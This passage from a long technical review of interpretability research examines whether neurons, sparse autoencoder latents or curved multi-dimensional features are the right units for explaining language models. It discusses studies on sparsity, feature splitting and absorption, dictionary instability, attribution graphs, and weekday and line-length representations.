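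Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this effect with an automated test of how easily one can tell the texts that activate one neuron from those that activate another. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of rarely active features. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on activations sampled from the whole range.

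Experiments can partly settle where to put the threshold. If silencing the weak activations hardly changes a model's predictions on a given kind of text, an explanation of how the model handles that text can leave them out. But these experiments can't decide whether voyages and the Titanic are one topic or two. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices, and thinks it matters more to know why things share a neuron.

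### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Six models were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each layer.

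In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
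| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The objection correctly implies that a small percentage of neurons can still make for a long explanation. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each has a perfect description. But the objection does not show that the neurons are unclear or that another unit would do better, because inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs, not what they respond to. The number needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which is 100 times as large in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

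One model needs more than 100,000 neurons for a single token and another needs only 100 to choose a verb form, but the two experiments treated the remaining neurons differently and measured different things. Arora and colleagues replaced the other neurons with their averages over similar sentences, which preserved everything those sentences had in common, and measured only the choice between two forms of a verb. A hundred neurons can therefore account for the choice between "is" and "are" without accounting for how the model predicts that a verb should come next. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text.

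The figure of 7.8 per cent for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested also needs correcting. Besides the experts chosen by the router, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

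The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. For example, a neuron that responds to any capitalised word would seem to detect place names if it only received texts about geography. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

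### One neuron that writes "John"

Most of these studies judge a neuron at least partly by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28, near the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes the word "John" more likely when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it writes the reverse of its w_down vector. Someone who read the vector without the minus sign would also miss "John".

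To interpret a vector in the model, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each coordinate of one vector changes each coordinate of another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in texts to estimate which words a vector in the stream tends to make more likely. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average.

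With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This is partly due to the architecture, because a neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector, so one side of it cannot write "Gospel" on one occasion and "password" on another. But the vector itself could have mixed unrelated concepts, as superposition would lead us to expect, so the rarity of such cases is evidence against this mixing in what neurons write.

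A finer analysis can still divide a neuron's weight vector. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) searched near a neuron's weight vectors for "vocabulary channels", directions that strongly affect only a few words. They then had a language model write texts that matched each channel's description. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did for 71 per cent of the channels, compared with 25 per cent for a random baseline. Removing a single channel could also stop the neuron from promoting a particular concept while leaving its other effects in place. The channels therefore describe something real, but their number doesn't show how many functions a neuron has, because Avrahamy and colleagues set it in advance by running the search 50 times on each weight vector.

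The question test resolves much of the disagreement about the "John" neuron. The things that make it fire include two unrelated subjects, but it writes only one word. A researcher who calls the neuron polysemantic and one who calls it clean can therefore both be right, like the two biologists who answered the interactor question and the beneficiary question about the sickle-cell gene. For the same reason, the 1 per cent that Shone and Dunlap found does not refute the low scores of 2023, which mostly concerned what makes neurons fire.

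Explaining behaviour usually requires knowing both what a neuron responds to and what it writes. Knowing that the neuron writes "John" explains its effect on the output, but not why it was active on this prompt and inactive on another. Predicting what the model will do with a new prompt requires knowing what the neuron responds to. What a neuron writes is also easier to interpret near the end of a model, where little computation remains before a word is chosen. An early neuron's output goes mainly to later neurons, and the words it eventually makes more likely may reveal little about its role.

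The neuron's activation can carry information about which John is meant only through its size. As with the "iy" neuron, later layers that treat the two cases differently must also be using other neurons. Researchers could find out whether they do by changing the activations of those other neurons.

Neurons do better on the independence test than one might expect. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which were meant to replace neurons as the unit of description, and found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same reading and writing vectors. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity. They also trained transcoders twice from different starting points. In most of the set-ups they tried, most of the features that appeared both times were near-copies of neurons.

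The early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found combinations of neurons for compounds like "social security", had few such copies. Transcoders also pick out two-word phrases much better than neurons do. In a test with 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model itself represents these phrases as separate features. If it does, the neuron may be the right unit of analysis in the model's late layers but not in its early ones.

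## Dictionaries of features learned from the same model

Transcoders are one of several methods that learn directions from a model's activations instead of using its neurons as the units of analysis. The best-known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Training another SAE on the same model can produce a different dictionary, whereas the model's neurons are fixed once its training ends. Researchers disagree about whether any of these dictionaries is the right one.

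### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector. The SAE first computes a list of numbers,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ),

and then uses them to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + W_d f.

The encoder matrix Wₑ has one row for each dictionary entry, and b and bₑ are biases. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is a direction of length 1, and the corresponding number in f is the amount of that direction in x. Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent or a feature. "Latent" is safer, because an entry may not match a feature that the model represents.

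Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its strength. The columns of W_d need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the columns long and the numbers in f tiny.

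The toy network with three features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Its features lie along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One dictionary could list these three directions, and another could list the four axis directions (right, left, up and down). Both rebuild the vector perfectly when a single feature has the value 1. For the second feature, the axis dictionary needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, while the three-direction dictionary needs only 1 of its second latent. Averaged over the three features, the total is 1.24 for the axis dictionary and 1 for the three-direction dictionary, so the penalty favours the dictionary that lists the true directions.

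Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, keep the k largest numbers in f and set the rest to zero instead of using a penalty.

### Features that match no neuron

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. The model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median latent in a dictionary of 4,096 scored 12.

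One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron most closely correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent's direction, because the SAE is trained only on activations, without information about their effect on the output.

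The features also recurred in a second transformer with different random starting weights. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Anthropic, where the researchers worked, announced that they had found "better units of analysis" than neurons. It also described the number of latents as a "knob" for changing the resolution of the view of the model. For example, the dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

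Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. But they left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported some early evidence for the second view. As the penalty varied, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice for the number of active latents. This is weak evidence, though, because a model composed of many features of gradually decreasing importance could also produce a smooth curve.

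### A latent for L that ignores "lion"

When a feature splits, the more general latent can fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, their total activity is 2. But if the SAE learns a direction for the "lion" latent that is halfway between the two, that latent can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with L" latent stays inactive.

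The reconstruction is as good as before and the penalty is smaller. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The general latent now responds to words that start with L, except "lion". Someone who used it to find words starting with L would miss "lion" without realizing it.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects in a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A classifier for the first letter L did much better with two latents than with one, which suggests that the feature had split. For N, one latent was enough. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Increasing the dictionary size can therefore make a feature harder to see as well as easier.

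### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

They tested completeness by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They counted a latent as novel if the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 45 degrees). Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. Latents that only repeated existing information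 would have increased the error, because the SAE would have added that information twice. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one. The sparsity penalty can produce such latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, is enough to describe every combination, but a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is therefore smaller with a "blue square" latent, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

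To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" represented each latent with about four of its 2,304 entries. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the latent out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields canonical units, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

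The stitching experiment clearly shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence against atomicity is less direct, because the meta-SAE divides directions, not the computations that use them. It explains only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, and the remainder may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from another famous German physicist. Even a perfect division would not show whether later layers use the "Germany" part of the Einstein direction separately or use the direction as a whole. One could test this by removing the "Germany" part and checking which facts about Einstein the model still gets right.

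### Different random seeds

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The SAEs had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

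By this standard, only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, only 30 per cent were. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

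Leask and colleagues had found that 94 per cent of latents matched between SAEs of the same size. They used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found this type more stable than TopK SAEs. The proportion of latents that recur therefore depends on the method as well as the model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency a goal, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from TopK SAEs. Many latents could still be unshared at that average. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

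To see which latents recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often.

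The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time. In a real model, some groups of unstable latents may also come from features that share a plane, and others may cover a curve, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

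Training on more data made the latents more stable, but about 8 per cent of those in the main GPT-2 experiment were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The ReLU SAE with a penalty reduced the unstable share to 0.3 per cent, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries came close to the usual accuracy, so stability need not reduce accuracy much if there is enough compute to train several SAEs first.

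Two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still have few matching features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE set up for 500 million tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

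### Readable features in a random network

Another worry is that an SAE might find readable latents in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the latent.

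In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the latents of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control experiment, in which the researchers replaced a word's vector with new random noise each time the word appeared in the trained model's input. A random network still produces similar vectors each time it is given the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a description such as "the word *file*" is easy to get right.

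In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract features, whereas in random models they still responded to one word or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same in their small model after shuffling its weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference in stability. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 had hardly any stable latents, even though some latents had excellent descriptions.

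A high interpretability score is therefore no evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. The evidence for the Arabic latent still holds because it includes the latent's effect on the model's predictions, and a network with random weights makes no sensible predictions to affect.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly. To measure the damage, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x. They usually report the result as the loss recovered,

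(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ the loss with all the activations set to zero. By this measure, a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79 per cent of what the MLP layer contributed in the study by Bricken and colleagues, and the best dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5 per cent.

These percentages can make a dictionary seem more accurate than it is. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, one participant gives the example of a model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and to 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91 per cent, but a rise of 1 in the loss means that the probability the model assigns to the correct next token typically falls to 37 per cent of what it was. The percentage also depends on the baseline. The smallest dictionary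 of Leask and colleagues recovers 91.5 per cent of the loss when the baseline is zeros and 87.6 per cent when it is average activations.

Bushnaq suggests asking instead how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE. The best result Bushnaq knew of, for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, was a tenth of the computing power used to train the original model, and most SAEs were probably worse. This is a rough extrapolation and predates the newest SAEs, but it shows that a figure above 90 per cent can accompany a large loss in performance. Reconstruction alone cannot be the aim, however, because the neurons themselves reconstruct a layer perfectly but explain nothing until someone works out what they do.

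The error also matters for attribution graphs, which use learned features to show how a model arrives at its answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced these graphs. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input of each MLP layer and predicts the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's latents replace the neurons, and the graph shows which latents were active on the prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. The researchers applied the method to an 18-layer language model and checked the graphs with further experiments.

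Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes two ways to run such a replacement. A full replacement model uses only the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLPs, so its errors accumulate. A local replacement model adds the transcoder's error back at every layer, so each MLP output on the chosen prompt matches the original exactly. If the latents contribute 7 points to a word's score and the error contributes 3, the local model gives the correct total of 10, but the latents account for only 7. An exact output is therefore not evidence that the graph is complete. Small graphs alone don't favour learned features either, since neurons gave equally small circuits for verb agreement.

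### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most thorough defence of true features, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from some large dictionary of "atoms". They prove that this dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller dictionary that describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some input.

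Real SAEs are too small to contain all the atoms, so Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary should recover more of them as it grows, starting with the most common. In their example, a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the single word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree on its own, this person would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk". These two words take up as much space as "tree" and "sidewalk" but make descriptions longer, so a dictionary with limited space does better with "tree" and "sidewalk". The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes has the opposite problem, because it has spare room and its objective favours using as few latents as possible at once.

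The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median share was 1 per cent.

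The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. This happened with a latent for words beginning with "a", whose match became worse as the dictionary grew and then improved. When allowed more active latents, the smaller SAEs kept the general feature. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers similar evidence from artificial data, where a poorly chosen limit led SAEs to mix features that tend to occur together.

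These results weaken the argument from splitting, but they do not show that language models compute with atoms. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries with one another and with labelled texts, and did not test what later layers read. Embedding models may also be an easy case. And their own theory leaves something undetermined when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with L" accompanies "lion". If a and c are the two directions and s and t their amounts, then

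s·a + t·c = (s + λt)·a + t·(c − λa)

for any λ that is not negative (a free number here, not the strength of the penalty). Both sides use two latents, which are active on the same words, but they disagree about which direction belongs to "lion".

### Elephants and the size of elephants

Bushnaq describes a case in which no single dictionary would fit even if every feature were real. In the example, a model has 50 directions for attributes like size and furriness, and represents each of 1,000 animals as a fixed combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses.

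Suppose a model represents an elephant as a vector made up of 0.8 of "size" and 0.6 of "greyness". A dictionary can describe this vector with those two latents or with a single "elephant" latent at a value of 1. If it uses all three latents at these values, they sum to twice the original vector. Halving the values corrects the sum, but the "size" latent is then 0.4, while the circuit that reads size receives 0.8.

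A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, since nothing in this model distinguishes an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still read the elephant direction, and that a graph drawn in terms of attributes would show each of those circuits with 50 connections. This reply seems right, since explaining what circuits do requires identifying the directions they read. It is unknown how often real models work this way, but *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports cases in which splitting prevented SAEs from finding the direction that mattered for the computation. Bushnaq proposes looking for circuits in the weights first, then inferring the features from what those circuits read and write.

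### Which differences between dictionaries matter

These studies do not draw on the units-of-selection debate, but applying its test of which question each one asks removes some of the conflict between them. Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary is complete and its entries indivisible, while Peng and colleagues asked whether the entries recur in other dictionaries. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can lack thousands of features even if most of its directions also appear in every larger dictionary.

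The test also supports Anthropic's comparison with a knob, but granularity is a matter of choice only when the coarser description leaves out nothing that affects the behaviour being explained. A researcher can use one base64 latent to tell whether a text contains base64, or three to tell which kind. But in the model of Bricken and colleagues, the latent for digits makes another digit less likely to follow than the latent for letters does, so an explanation with a single base64 latent would get the prediction after a digit wrong.

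Absorption raises the question of whether the model represents "starts with L" separately on every word that starts with L, which the intervention test can check. One can estimate the direction from words like "lamp" and "lemon", subtract it from the activation for "lion", and prompt the model for the word's first letter. If the representation is separate, the model should fail to give the letter but still identify a lion as an animal. If "lion" carries its first letter in some other way, the subtraction should have little effect. A dictionary with absorption and one without it can reconstruct the same activation equally well, but only one of them would lead a researcher to expect the correct result.

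Other differences have no such consequence. Changing λ in the equation for "lion" does not change the activation vector, and if later layers respond only to the sum, no experiment could show that one value is correct. The same is true of SAEs that divide a shared plane in different ways, unless later layers respond to particular directions in it. These cases resemble the rotated linear layer, but the Arabic direction differs because removing it has a specific effect on the model regardless of which dictionary is used to describe it. Some features can therefore be real even if there is no single correct list of all features.

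Learned dictionaries do less well on the independence test. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that a model's true features should be recognisable from its weights, without access to the full dataset. An SAE needs a large collection of activations, so its latents can reflect which things occur together in the texts as well as what the model does with them. The overlap between dictionaries trained on different texts is some evidence that the latents they share don't depend on the choice of texts, but it offers no such evidence for the rest.

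Local attribution graphs depend on something more important, the outputs of the original MLPs. They reach the right answer partly with information from the description they are meant to replace, as the gene-level account of altruism did when it used averages that already contained the grouping. One can measure this dependence by removing the error terms and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

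## Days of the week and line lengths as curves

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with single directions, each of which can only be present to a greater or lesser degree. This suits a property like "written in Arabic script", but it suits the days of the week less well because a scale from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Some two-dimensional features only combine two simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes to split it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for the first kind and breeds of dog for the second. A circle is irreducible because, on any pair of axes, knowing one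 coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility, and the points in each group lay around a circle in calendar order. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features and do not know whether few exist or their method misses them.

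### Two days after Monday

On a circle, adding days is a rotation. Put Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn further round. Adding two days turns a point (x, y) through θ = 2/7 of a turn, about 103 degrees, and takes it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), where cos θ = −0.22 and sin θ = 0.97.

Monday goes to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), goes to (1, 0), which is Monday, with no extra step for the start of a new week.

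A single direction is not enough to compute this sum. Wednesday and Saturday have the same first coordinate, −0.22, but two days after Wednesday is Friday, at −0.90, and two days after Saturday is Monday, at 1. A component that read only the first coordinate would give the same answer for both, so it would get at least one wrong.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also represents days and months as circles. A model can therefore have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

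To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. They also tried points off the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

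The experiment shows that the model gets the question's starting day from the circle, but not that it rotates the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Around layer 18, they located the part of the activation that holds the answer to "6+8=" and copied it into questions about months. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

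Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition, made the model output 14. This worked in over 60 per cent of cases, including those where the answer was exactly 100 too high. Copying from two questions that both have the answer "March" gave 3 for one and 15 for the other. These are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the different outputs are strong evidence that the model had not yet wrapped the sum round the year.

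The addition relies on only 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP layer left it at 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to a plane where numbers lie on a circle with that period. So the model computes with circles suited to decimal numbers. Small networks trained only on modular addition can use rotations that match the modulus, but Llama doesn't do this for months.

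### Seven points or a ring

A circle through the seven days also contains the points between them, which may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such fitted curves match distances between the model's outputs.

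Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the points between days. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, activations in later layers hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smooth only when they intervened close to the output, where the model has little left to compute.

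They also looked for something that the points between days might represent. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by more than an hour. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gap between them.

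The weekday circle therefore looks like seven separate states in a plane. This result may be especially easy to get with days, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test quantities that vary continuously.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. Some documents break every line before a fixed width, and a model that continues such a document has to work out when to break the next one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In tests on ordinary prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line. To do so, it must count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next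 word fits.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation. The count can still look like a single direction, because a linear formula applied to the activations after an early layer predicts it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Moving the activation to another count's position on the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

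A straight line would not work for comparing the count with the width. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a transformed vector for the current token by one for the earlier token. If count and width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product. For a count of 45, the product is 2,250 with a width of 50 and 3,600 with a width of 80, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with more room left.

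If the numbers instead lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character (a simplification of the real curve), the count of 45 is at 90 degrees and the widths of 50 and 80 are at 100 and 160 degrees. A head that rotates the count by 10 degrees lines it up with the width of 50, giving a score of cos 0° = 1, while the width of 80 scores cos 60° = 0.5. The head can use the same rotation to detect that five characters remain, whatever the width.

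Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curve. A single head's output can be nearly the same at two distances from the end, such as 5 and 17 characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The extra dimensions help keep neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to spread over a huge range or lie too close together to distinguish.

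### Ten features or one curve

The same count can also be described with learned features. A dictionary of 10 million latents contains ten that each respond to a particular stretch of a line, for example one to characters 35 to 55 and another to characters 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Together the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of description, in which each latent covers one stretch of a curve, from one in which a small group of latents spans the whole curve.

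Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by training probes and patching activations, but failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They learned from an attribution graph built from latents that the model tracks the count and the line width separately. But latents also break one operation into many pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If ten latents for the count interacted with ten for the width, describing a single head would take up to 100 connections, whereas describing it with the curve takes one rotation.

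The curve is simpler once someone has found it, and it supports predictions. After finding one head that rotates the curve, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would have to be others. But constructing the curve takes a lot of work, and the researcher has to know which variable runs along it. Gurnee and colleagues had no such variable for the choice of the next word, so they used only features there.

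They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the count into much the same stretches, whereas dictionaries often agree less than this. This makes the ten features look like a less arbitrary division of the curve, though the evidence comes from only one curve in one model.

### Whether all computation runs on features

Curves like these are relevant to the strong feature hypothesis, which is that networks compute everything with features stored as directions. A great deal of evidence supports the weak version, that networks store many features this way. Work on dictionaries often also assumes that each direction has one meaning that a person can state. If all this were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and one could check its safety by reading the list.

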